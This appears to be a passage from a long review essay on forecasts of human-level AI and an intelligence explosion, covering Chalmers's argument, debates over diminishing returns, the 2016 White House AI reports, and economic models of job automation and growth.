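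Chalmers, whose argument comes below, doubted in 2010 that hardware trends were a good guide to when human-level AI would arrive, because he thought the hard part was finding the right algorithms. He said he would be surprised to see it within three decades, but put its chance by 2100 at over one half. As of December 2026, Kurzweil's prediction of 2029 looks like the better guess.

### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

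Kurzweil's book drew enough public attention that AI researchers felt they should respond. In 2008 the president of AAAI, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, commissioned a panel of prominent researchers to study the long-term effects of AI, including the claims of Good and Vinge. Many of them met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the risks of genetic engineering.

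Horvitz and Selman (2009), who chaired the panel, reported its "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. The panel suggested telling the public that such radical outcomes were unlikely, and turning attention to nearer problems such as privacy, legal liability and malicious software that could learn. Horvitz and Selman also contrasted the biologists, who had to deal urgently with a sudden new power, with AI scientists, who openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing.

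The interim report gives no probabilities, dates or detailed arguments, so it's hard to tell whether the panel doubted that human-level AI was coming or doubted that it would lead to an intelligence explosion. Disappointing progress was decent evidence for the first doubt in 2009, but it has little bearing on the second. A later AAAI survey, published in March 2025, has the same limitation. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* reports that 76% of the 475 researchers surveyed thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. That is a judgment about one route to AGI, and people who share it can still disagree about what AGI would do.

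Some of the 2009 panellists wanted more research to define "intelligence explosion" and distinguish its kinds. A philosopher did much of that work in 2010.

### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt Good's argument so that a critic would have to say exactly which part was wrong. In slightly simplified form, it runs:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human, before long.
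2. If there is, there will soon afterwards be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. If there is, there will soon afterwards be superintelligence, at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon afterwards" means within decades, so the argument is compatible with general AI being centuries away. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", that is, if nothing stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems.

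Chalmers gives two reasons for the first premise. The brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. And evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it much faster. Some philosophers hold that a simulated brain would lack understanding or consciousness. Chalmers sets this objection aside by judging intelligence purely by behaviour, since a machine that acts as if it were superintelligent would transform the world with or without them. The evolutionary argument is weaker than it looks, because evolution may have needed a great deal of luck or a history too complex to repeat. Chalmers mentions this possibility but still finds the premise plausible.

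The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction isn't extendible, because people can't improve it to produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain isn't either, because a more accurate copy of a person is still only as intelligent as that person. A learning algorithm probably is extendible, because its developers can improve it or train it for longer. The general-purpose models of 2026 come from learning algorithms, so this premise is better supported than it was in 2010.

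### The proportionality thesis

Good left open whether his machine could design one better than itself. Chalmers filled this gap with his proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

Suppose people have an intelligence of 100 and build a machine with 110. By the thesis, a designer that is 10% more intelligent than people can build something 10% more intelligent than people could, which is 121. That machine can build one of 133, and so on. At this rate, it takes 49 generations to reach 100 times the human level. Chalmers points out that the thesis need hold only for one type of AI system, and only for enough generations to reach superintelligence.

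Chalmers restates the argument without relying on "intelligence". It needs only an ability that helps to produce more of itself, such as programming, and another ability that we care about and that rises with it. If better programs write still better programs, and scientific ability rises with programming ability, both abilities will grow rapidly. The system could start well below the human level overall, as long as it can improve itself. This is a more careful version of the idea that a narrow system might start the loop before anyone has built AGI.

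Whether the thesis is true depends partly on the scale used to measure intelligence. Chalmers notes that if the argument works for one measure, it will almost certainly fail for some other, such as the logarithm of the first. In Legg and Hutter's measure, for example, the weights add up to at most 1, so no agent can score more than 1. If an ordinary person scored 0.02, nothing could score 100 times as high, yet an agent with a score of 0.9 might still easily outperform the whole human race. An intelligence explosion matters because of what the machines can do, so a score is useful here only if it tracks that.

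### Obstacles and defeaters

Chalmers sorts the ways in which an explosion could fail to happen into three groups.

| Obstacle | What goes wrong | Chalmers's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Better designers stop producing much better designers | An upper limit to intelligence; people unable to build anything cleverer than themselves; diminishing returns |
| Correlation | The ability that grows has little effect on the abilities people care about | Programming improves but science or diplomacy doesn't |
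| Manifestation | Someone could build the next system, but nobody does | War, lack of energy or money, unwillingness, deliberate prevention |

Only the last row lists defeaters. Without this distinction, the argument would amount to "there will be a singularity unless something prevents it", and the same could be said of nearly any event.

Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were motivational. People might decide not to build such systems, or governments might ban them. The machines might also see that creating a successor was against their interests, as Good had suggested. When Chalmers raised the subject with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, they agreed that their government would probably not stop the research, because a foreign power would then build such systems first. If they were right, competition makes motivational defeaters less likely, though an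 agreement among the competitors could reverse that effect.

Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to a singularity, and he invited opponents to attack the proportionality thesis. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), he answered 26 commentaries on his original article and was mildly disappointed that none of them concentrated on that thesis.

### The objection from diminishing returns

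In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh observed that AI systems often improve quickly at first and then get much harder to improve, so the gains from self-improvement could shrink too quickly to produce an intelligence explosion. Walsh also distinguished the ability to do a task from the ability to improve at it, since a program can learn to play Go superbly without getting better at learning.

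Chalmers's example of diminishing returns is a 10% gain that leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. Halving is a steep decline, and milder declines give very different results. The table starts from an intelligence of 1 and a first gain of 10%.

| Each percentage gain, as a share of the one before | Intelligence in the long run |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 |
| 90% | 2.7 |
| 95% | 7 |
| 98% | 132 |
| 100% | no limit |

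Returns diminish in every row but the last. At 95%, the process ends with a system that is impressive but not superintelligent by Chalmers's standard. At 98%, it passes 100 times the human level after 144 generations, about three times as many as with no decline. So neither a critic who shows that returns diminish nor a defender who shows that they diminish slowly has settled whether the process reaches superintelligence. The outcome depends on a difference of a few percentage points in a quantity that nobody had measured when Chalmers and Walsh were writing.

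In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) makes the fullest case that the decline is too steep. He grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence, but denies that the expected growth would follow. His objection would therefore still apply if AGI arrived, unlike any scepticism based on the slow progress of 2009.

He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the first fish are easy to catch and the rest are deeper and more cunning. American regulators approved over forty drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Artificial researchers would face the same difficulty, because it lies in the problems. Even a small decline becomes large over many cycles, as the 95% row shows.

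Thorstad also attacks the evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers had argued that the fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the very start of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than him and still couldn't have designed a computer, so the case doesn't show that design ability rises with intelligence. This criticism seems right, and it leaves the thesis with little direct support, though it doesn't show that the thesis is false.

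### Replies

Chalmers replies that a 10% gain in intelligence might bring breakthroughs that make the next gain larger than 10%. He adds that even if intelligence soon levelled off, a modest gain combined with a large increase in speed would have some of the same effects. The second point is stronger because it doesn't depend on the proportionality thesis.

A more specific reply uses Thorstad's own figures. He criticises Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* models the rate of improvement as design effort divided by the difficulty of improving the system further. Bostrom assumes that the difficulty falls as intelligence rises, so that intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. He justifies this by saying that computer capacity had doubled about every 18 months with roughly constant effort. But Thorstad points out that the research needed to keep up Moore's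 law rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.

This refutes Bostrom's justification but does less damage to the idea of a loop. Chips doubled in capacity about 21 times in those 43 years while research effort rose 18-fold, so each doubling needed only about 14% more research than the last. If the researchers were programs running on the chips, each doubling in capacity would also double their number. In Solomonoff's model of the loop, computing power still becomes infinite on a finite date unless each doubling requires at least twice as much research as the one before. Chips needed far less than that, so their history looks more like evidence for an explosion than against one.

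Thorstad could give two good answers. First, chip research also needs factories, energy and materials, which don't double when the number of researchers does. Second, past trends may not last. The smallest transistors are about ten times as wide as an atom, and at that size heat and quantum effects cause problems. A 14% increase per doubling could suddenly become 100%.

He also argues that large increases in computing power bring only small gains in intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but it would be strange to say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, which found that performance improved only linearly as computing power grew exponentially.

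Whether progress looks linear or exponential also depends on the choice of scale. Chess and Go players have Elo ratings, where a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one at any level. If a program gains 400 points every few years, its rating rises in a straight line, while its odds against a fixed opponent multiply by ten each time. A straight line on a chart therefore isn't, by itself, evidence of slow progress. Weather forecasts have no such conversion, though, so this isn't enough to defend the claim that intelligence grows in step with computing power.

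Genewein and colleagues leave open whether capabilities will grow linearly or exponentially as effective computing power grows exponentially. They cite the International AI Safety Report, which found that progress on many benchmarks had sped up in recent years. Investment was also growing rapidly, so the speedup can't show what would happen if AI systems had to supply the effort themselves. AI systems have only begun to automate AI research, and Genewein and colleagues say that nobody knows when the frictions will start to slow progress.

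## 2013–2016: general AI is judged decades away, and job forecasts assume it

In October 2016 the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a general survey of AI by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US government. The council reported that private-sector experts did not expect general AI "for at least decades", and it agreed with them. In the covering letter, two presidential advisers said they thought it very unlikely that machines would reach broad human-level intelligence within 20 years.

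The council concluded that worries about superintelligence should have "little impact on current policy". A second White House report, published in December, forecast the effect of AI on jobs and assumed that AI would remain a set of separate tools. Half of the 20 years have now passed. The forecast about general AI may still come true, but the main reason behind it has not held up.

### How wide the agreement was

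Few people in the field would have objected at the time. A month earlier, a panel of seventeen experts had reached a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), a report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. The study is a long-running Stanford University project modeled on the AAAI panel of 2008–09. The experts found that no "general purpose" AI existed, and wrote that each application took years of research and its own careful construction. They did not expect a race of superhuman robots soon and doubted that one was even possible.

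The White House had also asked the public for comments. *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, collects some of the replies. AAAI replied that most AI researchers were sceptical about the superintelligence in Nick Bostrom's book. The AI group of the ACM, a large society of computer scientists, thought that superintelligence and the singularity were decades away and might never come. President Obama told *Wired* magazine that general AI might take "three decades, five decades, whatever the latest estimates are". But in other replies to the White House, a company called GoodAI described how it was trying to build general AI, and Bostrom's institute listed research that could start at once on controlling learning systems.

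Experts agreed less than "at least decades" suggests. In a footnote, the council gave the range of expert opinion as 2030 to centuries from now. It also cited a poll in which half of the AI researchers thought general AI was at least 50% likely by 2040. Someone who gives even odds by 2040 but only a tiny chance by 2036 must place almost half of the total probability in the four years between.

### Separate methods for separate problems

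The council's main reason was that narrow AI consisted of separate problems. Researchers solved each one with a mix of shared tools and algorithms designed for that problem, so they could not extend any one solution into generally intelligent behaviour. Decades of attempts had made little progress.

This was a fair description of AI in 2016. A program that labelled photographs couldn't translate a sentence, and making it bigger wouldn't have helped. But in the same report, the council also described machine learning as a general approach to solving many different problems, given data about them. If so, a system's breadth might depend on the breadth of its data, and nobody had yet tried training a very large model on most of the text on the internet.

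In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, a neural network design they had developed for translation, which was one of the council's examples of a narrow application. Today's large language models are based on it. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, could translate or do simple sums when given a few examples, although its developers had written no separate method for either task. The council had good evidence that narrow solutions hadn't yet generalised, but it was wrong to infer that they couldn't.

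General-purpose models may well still fall short of the council's definition of general AI, which requires the ability to perform the full range of cognitive tasks. The missing abilities, such as learning continually from experience, might need methods of their own. If so, the 20-year forecast could still prove correct. But this is a much weaker claim than the council's, which was that "a broad chasm" separated the AI of 2016 from general AI.

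### Simon's chess forecast

The council's next reason was the field's history of excessive optimism. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within a decade. It took 40 years. Early forecasts of automatic translation were just as optimistic, but translation programs became usable only in the few years before the report. The council also cited a review of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012, most of which put general AI about 20 years away.

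This record is a good reason to distrust enthusiasts who predict when general AI will arrive. It's a weaker reason to believe it will arrive later, because the record shows only that people are bad at forecasting AI. The council cited another review, which found that technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than tossing a coin, but the council's own forecast looked 20 years ahead.

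Experts had also begun to underestimate how fast AI would improve. On a well-known image recognition test, where people get about 5% of the answers wrong, the best program's error rate fell from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015. The council noted that the pace of improvement in this period had surprised AI experts. In 2016, someone looking at the whole record could reasonably have considered both earlier and later dates for general AI, but the council used it only to argue for later ones.

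### From one skill to many

The council also warned against assuming that a machine with one impressive skill has many others. Some commentators had drawn that conclusion after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a leading Go professional in March 2016. AAAI criticized the same assumption in its reply to the White House.

The warning that one skill doesn't imply breadth is still logically correct, but people underestimated how much the choice of task matters. To predict the next word of a chemistry exam, a court judgment or a joke, a model has to learn something about chemistry, law or humour. Next-word prediction is a single, precisely defined task, but a system that does it very well will have many other skills. The industry found this exception to the general rule within about four years.

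### Signs that the council asked the government to watch for

The council planned for the possibility that it was wrong. It recommended that the government watch for AI milestones at home and abroad, and that companies report when they were close to one. It had asked researchers what would show that general AI might be approaching, and it grouped their answers into three kinds.

| Sign | Example from 2016 | By December 2026 |
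|---|---|---|
| One system handles a wider range of loosely defined tasks | A robot that matches a person at all routine housecleaning | General-purpose models do this for much desk work, but the robot still seems to be missing |
| One method does what used to take several | A single method for a large group of applications | Transformers process text, images and speech |
| Learning carries over to new tasks | A model trained on English–Spanish translation quickly learns Chinese–French, or writes poems in Russian | Language models do both |

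The translation example came true almost immediately. In November 2016, researchers at Google described a system that had learned from Japanese–English and Korean–English examples and could then translate between Japanese and Korean, a pair it hadn't been trained on. By the early 2020s, anyone using the council's list would have had to conclude that general AI might be approaching. But the list can't show how close it is, because the researchers didn't say how far away general AI would be once each milestone was reached.

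### The intelligence explosion and current policy

In a footnote to its short passage on the intelligence explosion, the council called it "far from certain" that explosive growth is likely or even possible, and suggested that machine intelligence might keep rising gradually after it passes the human level. This suggestion roughly corresponds to p being no greater than 1 in the equation dx/dt = k·xᵖ. The council gave no argument for it, and its reasons for thinking general AI is distant have no bearing on it.

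The council argued more carefully for ignoring superintelligence in current policy. It said the best policies for the near and medium term were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified: the government should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems, and fund research on more distant ones. This makes sense if general AI is far away, since there will be time to change course. With less time, the best policies depend on whether the fears are justified. For example, testing a model for dangerous abilities before its release is far more useful for a system that might be able to do almost anything than for a shopping recommender.

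### Hibbard's complaint

Bill Hibbard, who had published a book on superintelligent machines in 2002, thought the council had badly underestimated AI. The council had written that many people compared AI's promise to that of mobile computing. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (Hibbard, 2016), he instead compared it to the appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. He suspected that the officials knew better and were trying not to alarm the public.

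Like Chalmers, Hibbard argued that minds have a physical basis and that technology would therefore match and then surpass them. Machines would eventually do every job better and more cheaply than people. He also described a feedback loop that, unlike Good's, depends on money. Human brains are roughly similar in intelligence, but people could build artificial ones in any size, as they do ships. The rich would buy larger brains and use them to get richer, until a few minds were so far ahead that ordinary people couldn't understand the language those minds used to discuss policy.

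Hibbard gave no date, and he could be right about all of it even if general AI were still 50 years away, so he didn't really contradict the council's forecast. He objected to the council's sense of proportion. His prediction about conversational machines has held up well. He expected companies to work hard on machines that converse as well as people do, and expected users to adopt them as constant companions, which would give the machines great power to manipulate. The council's report treats conversation as one application among many. Hibbard also wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system, whereas the council's recommendations on openness were much narrower.

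### The December report and its premise

The Executive Office of the President published *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* on 20 December 2016. Its covering letter repeats the 20-year judgment but changes "very unlikely" to "unlikely". The report describes AI as a collection of technologies that people apply to specific tasks, and concludes from this that AI would affect some jobs much more than others.

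The premise that general AI was decades away let economists treat AI as a set of tools and go through a list of occupations, asking which ones the tools could take over. A machine that could do any mental task would make this exercise pointless, because it could take over every desk job on the list. The Executive Office relied on two existing studies of this kind, whose estimates of the share of jobs at risk differed by a factor of five.

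### How Frey and Osborne reached 47%

The higher estimate comes from two Oxford researchers. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, set out to measure how easily computers could take over each occupation in the United States:

1. They took descriptions of 702 occupations from O*NET, a US government database of what each job involves. These occupations covered about 97% of American jobs.
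2. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand. An occupation got a 1 if state-of-the-art equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not. They chose the occupations they felt surest about.
3. They picked nine O*NET scores for abilities that machines lacked. Three concern perception and handling objects (finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces). Two concern creativity (originality and fine arts), and four concern social skill (perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others).
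4. They trained a statistical model to predict the labels from the nine scores, and then used it on all 702 occupations.

The model gives each occupation a number f and turns it into a probability with the formula P = 1/(1 + e^(−f)). An f of 0 means 50%, 0.85 means 70%, and 3.9 means 98%. Frey and Osborne called anything above 70% high risk. Those occupations contained 47% of American jobs. Another 19% of jobs were at medium risk and 33% at low risk.

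They claimed only that machines could potentially do the high-risk jobs within some unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two". They did not try to predict how many jobs would actually disappear or how many new ones would appear.

To check the model, the researchers trained it on half of the labelled occupations and tested it on the other half, repeating this a hundred times. Given a random occupation labelled 1 and a random one labelled 0, the model ranks them correctly about 89% of the time. This shows that the researchers' hand labels follow a pattern in the nine scores, but it can't show that the labels are right, because nobody had yet automated the occupations.

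Frey and Osborne's forecast therefore depends on the three bottlenecks. They thought that computers could already do almost any task outside them, given enough data to learn from, while tasks inside them would probably stay with people for a decade or two. They said creativity was a bottleneck because nobody could state human creative values clearly enough to put them in a program. For social skill, they pointed to chatbots that failed to pass for human because people couldn't spell out all the common sense that conversation requires.

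But Frey and Osborne also described a task that was automated even though no one had spelled out its rules. In 2004 two economists judged that a left turn against oncoming traffic involved too many factors for anyone to find the rules. Six years later Google announced that it had self-driving cars. Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018) explain more generally in *What Can Machines Learn and What Does It Mean for Occupations* that people know more than they can tell, and that machine learning gets around this by working out the rules from examples. Frey and Osborne accepted this for driving but not for conversation or design, though human writing and pictures turned out to contain an enormous number of examples of both.

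### How the same jobs became 9%

The lower estimate comes from *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), a study by Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. They objected that machines take over tasks, and that people with the same job title often do quite different tasks. They used a survey in which individual workers reported what they did at work.

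The survey recorded occupations only in broad groups, so each American worker matched several of Frey and Osborne's probabilities. Arntz and colleagues first gave all the matches equal weight and estimated how the probabilities varied with workers' tasks, education, pay and other characteristics. They then gave more weight to the probabilities that fitted each worker best, estimated again, and repeated this until the weights stopped changing. The risk of automation was lower in jobs that involved cooperating with colleagues, influencing others or needing higher education, and higher in jobs that involved selling, exchanging information or working with the fingers and hands.

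They used the formula to predict a probability for each worker and kept the 70% threshold. Only 9% of American workers were above it. The average across 21 countries was also 9%, and national figures ranged from 6% in Korea and Estonia to 12% in Austria and Germany.

Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% probability of automation, so in a group of 1,000 clerks, all would count as high risk. Arntz and colleagues point out that only 24% of people in the occupation, or 240 of the 1,000, do their job without group work or face-to-face contact. The other 760 spend part of their time on work that tends to lower a worker's risk. If only the 240 are still counted as high risk, the total falls by about three-quarters. This is an illustration, since the 24% describes how clerks work and doesn't estimate their risk. The same calculation for retail salespeople, whom Frey and Osborne put at 92%,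 leaves 40 in 1,000.

The objection about tasks seems right, but it is less clear that contact with people protects a job. Cashiers deal with customers face to face, yet Frey and Osborne note that self-service machines have largely replaced them. Much depends on whether customers value the contact itself. A clerk who meets people only to explain the accounts could lose both tasks to software that keeps the books and answers questions about them.

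Part of the difference may also come from the statistics. Suppose half of all workers have a score of 95% and half have 5%. If the survey answers only partly distinguish the two groups, a formula based on them might predict 65% for the first and 35% for the second. The average stays at 50%, but the share of workers above 70% falls from half to none. Arntz and colleagues found that predictions bunched towards the middle. They attribute this to the mixture of tasks within occupations, which probably explains much of it, but imperfect prediction would have a similar effect.

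Job losses could exceed 9%. If software takes over half of every bookkeeping clerk's work, no clerk's job is fully automatable, but an employer with ten clerks may need only five. Arntz and colleagues argue that losses could also be smaller, because firms are slow to adopt new technology, workers can switch to other tasks, and cheaper production can create more demand.

The Executive Office didn't choose between the two studies and gave the range as 9% to 47%. For comparison, it noted that shrinking and closing businesses destroy about 6% of American jobs every three months, while others create slightly more. If 47% of jobs disappeared evenly over 20 years, this would add about 0.6% a quarter, or a tenth of the normal rate. That makes the larger figure much less frightening, but only if the losses are spread across occupations. A waiter whose restaurant closes can look for work at another,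 but automation could remove most of the jobs in an occupation at once. The Executive Office made this point too, and cited research showing that people who lose their jobs to events like plant closures can still earn at least 10% less ten or more years later.

### Low-paid workers were supposed to be most at risk

Using Frey and Osborne's probabilities, the president's Council of Economic Advisers sorted occupations by pay:

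| Hourly wage | Jobs under pressure from automation |
|---|---|
| Under $20 | 83% |
| $20 to $40 | 31% |
| Over $40 | 4% |

The text describes these figures as shares of jobs, but the chart's axis labels them as median probabilities, a different measure. The pattern is clear either way. Arntz and colleagues found a similar pattern for education. Among American workers who hadn't finished high school, 44% were in highly automatable jobs, compared with 1% of those with a bachelor's degree.

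The wage pattern follows almost directly from the choice of bottlenecks. Well-paid workers such as managers, lawyers and designers score highly on negotiation and originality, so a model that assumes machines lack these abilities will rate their jobs as safe. The Executive Office also wrote that AI still could not replicate creativity, human judgment, or social or general intelligence. It expected that jobs requiring these abilities or skilled hands would thrive, and that human judgment would become more valuable as machines made better predictions.

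Brynjolfsson and colleagues also started from the view that general AI was far off, but they found almost no relationship between an occupation's wages and how suitable its work was for machine learning. They asked people on a crowdsourcing website to rate 2,069 work activities against 23 statements about whether machine learning could do them, and combined the ratings into scores for 964 occupations. Massage therapists scored lowest, while concierges and mechanical drafters scored highest, just ahead of undertakers. The correlation between an occupation's score and its wage rank was −0.14, so one explains about 2% of the variation in the other.

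They also found that most occupations included some tasks suited to machine learning, but that few if any consisted entirely of them. They expected firms to redesign jobs more often than eliminate them. The study measures where machine learning might be useful, which is broader than where it could replace a worker, so the two wage results aren't directly comparable. But it suggests that the steep wage gradient of 2016 depended heavily on the abilities that Frey and Osborne had treated as out of reach for machines. Estimates for language models, from 2023 onwards, reversed the gradient.

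The belief about manual skill has held up better than the one about creativity. General-purpose models now write advertisements, draw illustrations and compose songs. Whether this is real creativity is debatable, and Klainerman would want a new theory of physics before calling it that, but most people in creative jobs earn their living from more ordinary work like this.

### The drivers

In the December report's most specific forecast, the Council of Economic Advisers estimated that automated vehicles threatened, or would substantially change, 2.2 to 3.1 million existing jobs. It multiplied the number of people in each driving occupation in May 2015 by the share of those jobs it thought vulnerable.

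| Occupation | Jobs, May 2015 | Share threatened | Jobs threatened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy truck drivers | 1,678,280 | 80–100% | 1,342,620–1,678,280 |
| Light truck and delivery drivers | 826,510 | 20–60% | 165,300–495,910 |
| School and special-client bus drivers | 505,560 | 30–40% | 151,670–202,220 |
| Self-employed drivers, such as Uber drivers | 364,000 | 90–100% | 328,000–364,000 |
| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | 180,960 | 60–100% | 108,580–180,960 |
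| Transit and intercity bus drivers | 168,620 | 60–100% | 101,170–168,620 |

The shares depend on what each job involves besides driving. School bus drivers also look after children, so the economists expected most of those jobs to survive in some form. Long-distance truck drivers have fewer other duties, and they make up more than half of the total at both ends of the range.

So far there is no sign of these losses among heavy truck drivers, the largest group. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, whose figures the economists had used, counted a little over 2 million of them in May 2024, roughly a fifth more than in 2015. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, but they arrived later and spread more slowly than many people expected in 2016. The One Hundred Year Study predicted that self-driving transport would soon be commonplace. It also predicted that traffic jams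 and parking problems would become obsolete in a typical North American city by 2030, which now looks very unlikely.

The official estimate is harder to fault. The economists said that the changes could take years or decades, and that they were counting exposed jobs without subtracting any new ones. Because the estimate gave no date, a rise in the number of truck drivers can't refute it and can only show that it was of little use for planning in the first eight or nine years. Frey and Osborne's 2013 prediction is easier to fault because it said truck driving would "soon" be automated.

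The October report had already explained why driving might take a long time. American roads have about one death for every 100 million vehicle miles, so a machine has to handle many rare situations correctly just to match human drivers. Some of these require breaking the usual rules, such as crossing a double yellow line to avoid an accident. A language model that gets one answer in twenty wrong can still be useful to someone who checks its work, but nobody would accept that error rate in a forty-ton truck. This helps to explain why AI became capable of work in the jobs that looked safest in 2016 before it could do many of those expected to be automated.

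### "The End of Work?"

The December report drops its premise in only one place, a box of about a page titled "The End of Work?". The box describes a more radical view, that AI differs from earlier machines because it can reproduce intelligence itself. Earlier technologies replaced some workers and made others more productive, but on this view AI might not make many people more productive at all. The Executive Office noted that machines were already improving at translation, basic writing and composing music, and it expected people's remaining advantages to erode over time. This fits poorly with the main text, which cites creativity and judgment as reasons for confidence.

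The box also describes "superstar-biased" technological change, an idea from Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee in which most of the gains go to a group much smaller than highly skilled workers as a whole. If production no longer needed much human labour, society might have to find some way other than wages to share out what it produced. The Executive Office called this scenario speculative and said it was included to encourage discussion. It ended by suggesting that AI might well create new jobs, as earlier technologies had.

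If general AI was unlikely within 20 years, it was reasonable for the report to cover this possibility in a box and devote the rest to ordinary automation. The policy advice reflects the same judgment. The White House proposed investing in AI, educating and training people for new jobs, and strengthening support for those who lost their jobs. It noted that the United States spent only 0.1% of national income on programmes that help people into work, compared with an average of 0.6% in other OECD countries. More training would help a truck driver become a nurse or a technician, but it would do little in the world described in the box, where employers would have no reason to hire the nurse either.

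## 2017–2024: economic models of partial and complete automation

The White House report of December 2016 discussed ordinary automation in its main text and used a separate text box to discuss the end of work. Over the next few years, economists modeled both with the same equations. They divided all the work in an economy into tasks and tracked the share that machines can do. Narrow AI raises this share gradually, and an AI that could do everything people do would raise it to 100%. AI that matched people only at mental work would leave the share below 100% until robots could match people at physical work.

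Wages and growth can behave very differently when 95% of tasks are automated than when all of them are. Two centuries of automation have not left workers poorer, and the reason helps explain this difference.

### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) model production as a set of tasks, each of which either people or capital (machines and software) can do. Their example is making a shirt, which includes design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting and transport. They arrange the tasks in a line, with those that suit people best at the top. Machines do the tasks up to a point I, and people do those between I and the top, N. The line always has a length of 1, so every new task at the top pushes an old one off the bottom. In the simplest version, workers' share of total income is N − I.

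Suppose people do 60% of the tasks and the economy produces 100, so wages total 60. A new machine then takes over another 10% of the tasks, and workers' share of output falls to 50%. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the displacement effect. The machine also makes production cheaper, which raises output and the demand for people in the remaining tasks (the productivity effect). If output rises to 110, wages total 55, and workers as a group are worse off. They break even only if output reaches 120. The worst machines for workers are those that barely outperform the people they replace, because they displace as many people as better machines would but add little output.

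New tasks have the opposite effect. If inventors create enough work suited to people to raise N by 0.1, workers' share returns to 60%, and wages total 66 even if output stays at 110. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect, and they credit it with keeping workers' share of income fairly stable in the past. About half of American employment growth between 1980 and 2015 took place in occupations whose job titles or tasks had changed. But Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate from industry data that displacement was stronger and reinstatement considerably weaker in the last 30 years of their data than in the decades before.

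Reinstatement requires people to be better than machines at the new tasks. This was a safe assumption for looms and tractors, which can't learn new tasks, but it would fail for a machine that could learn them as quickly and cheaply as people do.

### If machines do 90% of the work

Suppose a project takes ten hours, and machines learn to do nine hours of the work instantly. The last hour still takes an hour, so someone who used to finish one project in ten hours now finishes ten. Output rises tenfold, and faster machines can't raise it further. If machines instantly do a share s of the work, output is multiplied by 1/(1 − s), which is 2 at 50%, 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%. The limit disappears only at 100%.

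Bottleneck tasks rule out infinite output, but a tenfold rise would still be an upheaval. An economy growing at 2% a year takes about 116 years to grow tenfold. If AI made this happen in 20 years, growth would average about 12% a year.

The calculation assumes that workers can move to the tasks that remain. If typists worked nine of the ten hours and a surgeon worked one, automating the typing would produce no extra operations until some typists had become surgeons. The calculation also assumes that every project needs the same mixture of tasks, but people buy more of whatever gets cheaper. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 0, the tasks go together in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. If σ is 1, each task keeps its share of total spending however cheap it gets, and if σ is above 1, a task that gets cheaper takes a growing share.

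In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) calculate that if machines suddenly became infinitely good at tasks that make up a share s of the economy, and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

| Share of the economy | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
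| 33% (a rough figure for all mental work) | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main value for σ. Infinitely good software would then make the economy about 1% richer, and infinite productivity in all mental work would add less than a fifth. These gains are small partly because the formula leaves displaced workers idle. With a σ of 0, the formula gives no gain from automating 90% of the work, while the project example gives a tenfold gain, entirely because workers move to the last hour. The 2% for software is also only its share of spending today. If better software can drive lorries or keep accounts, its share of the tasks rises, and the table's row for its current share no longer applies.

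### Steady growth and two kinds of explosion

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, applied this logic to growth over time. They started from the economist William Baumol's observation that industries with fast-rising productivity, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy because their products get cheap. Spending shifts to whatever is still expensive, and growth ends up depending on work that is "essential and yet hard to improve".

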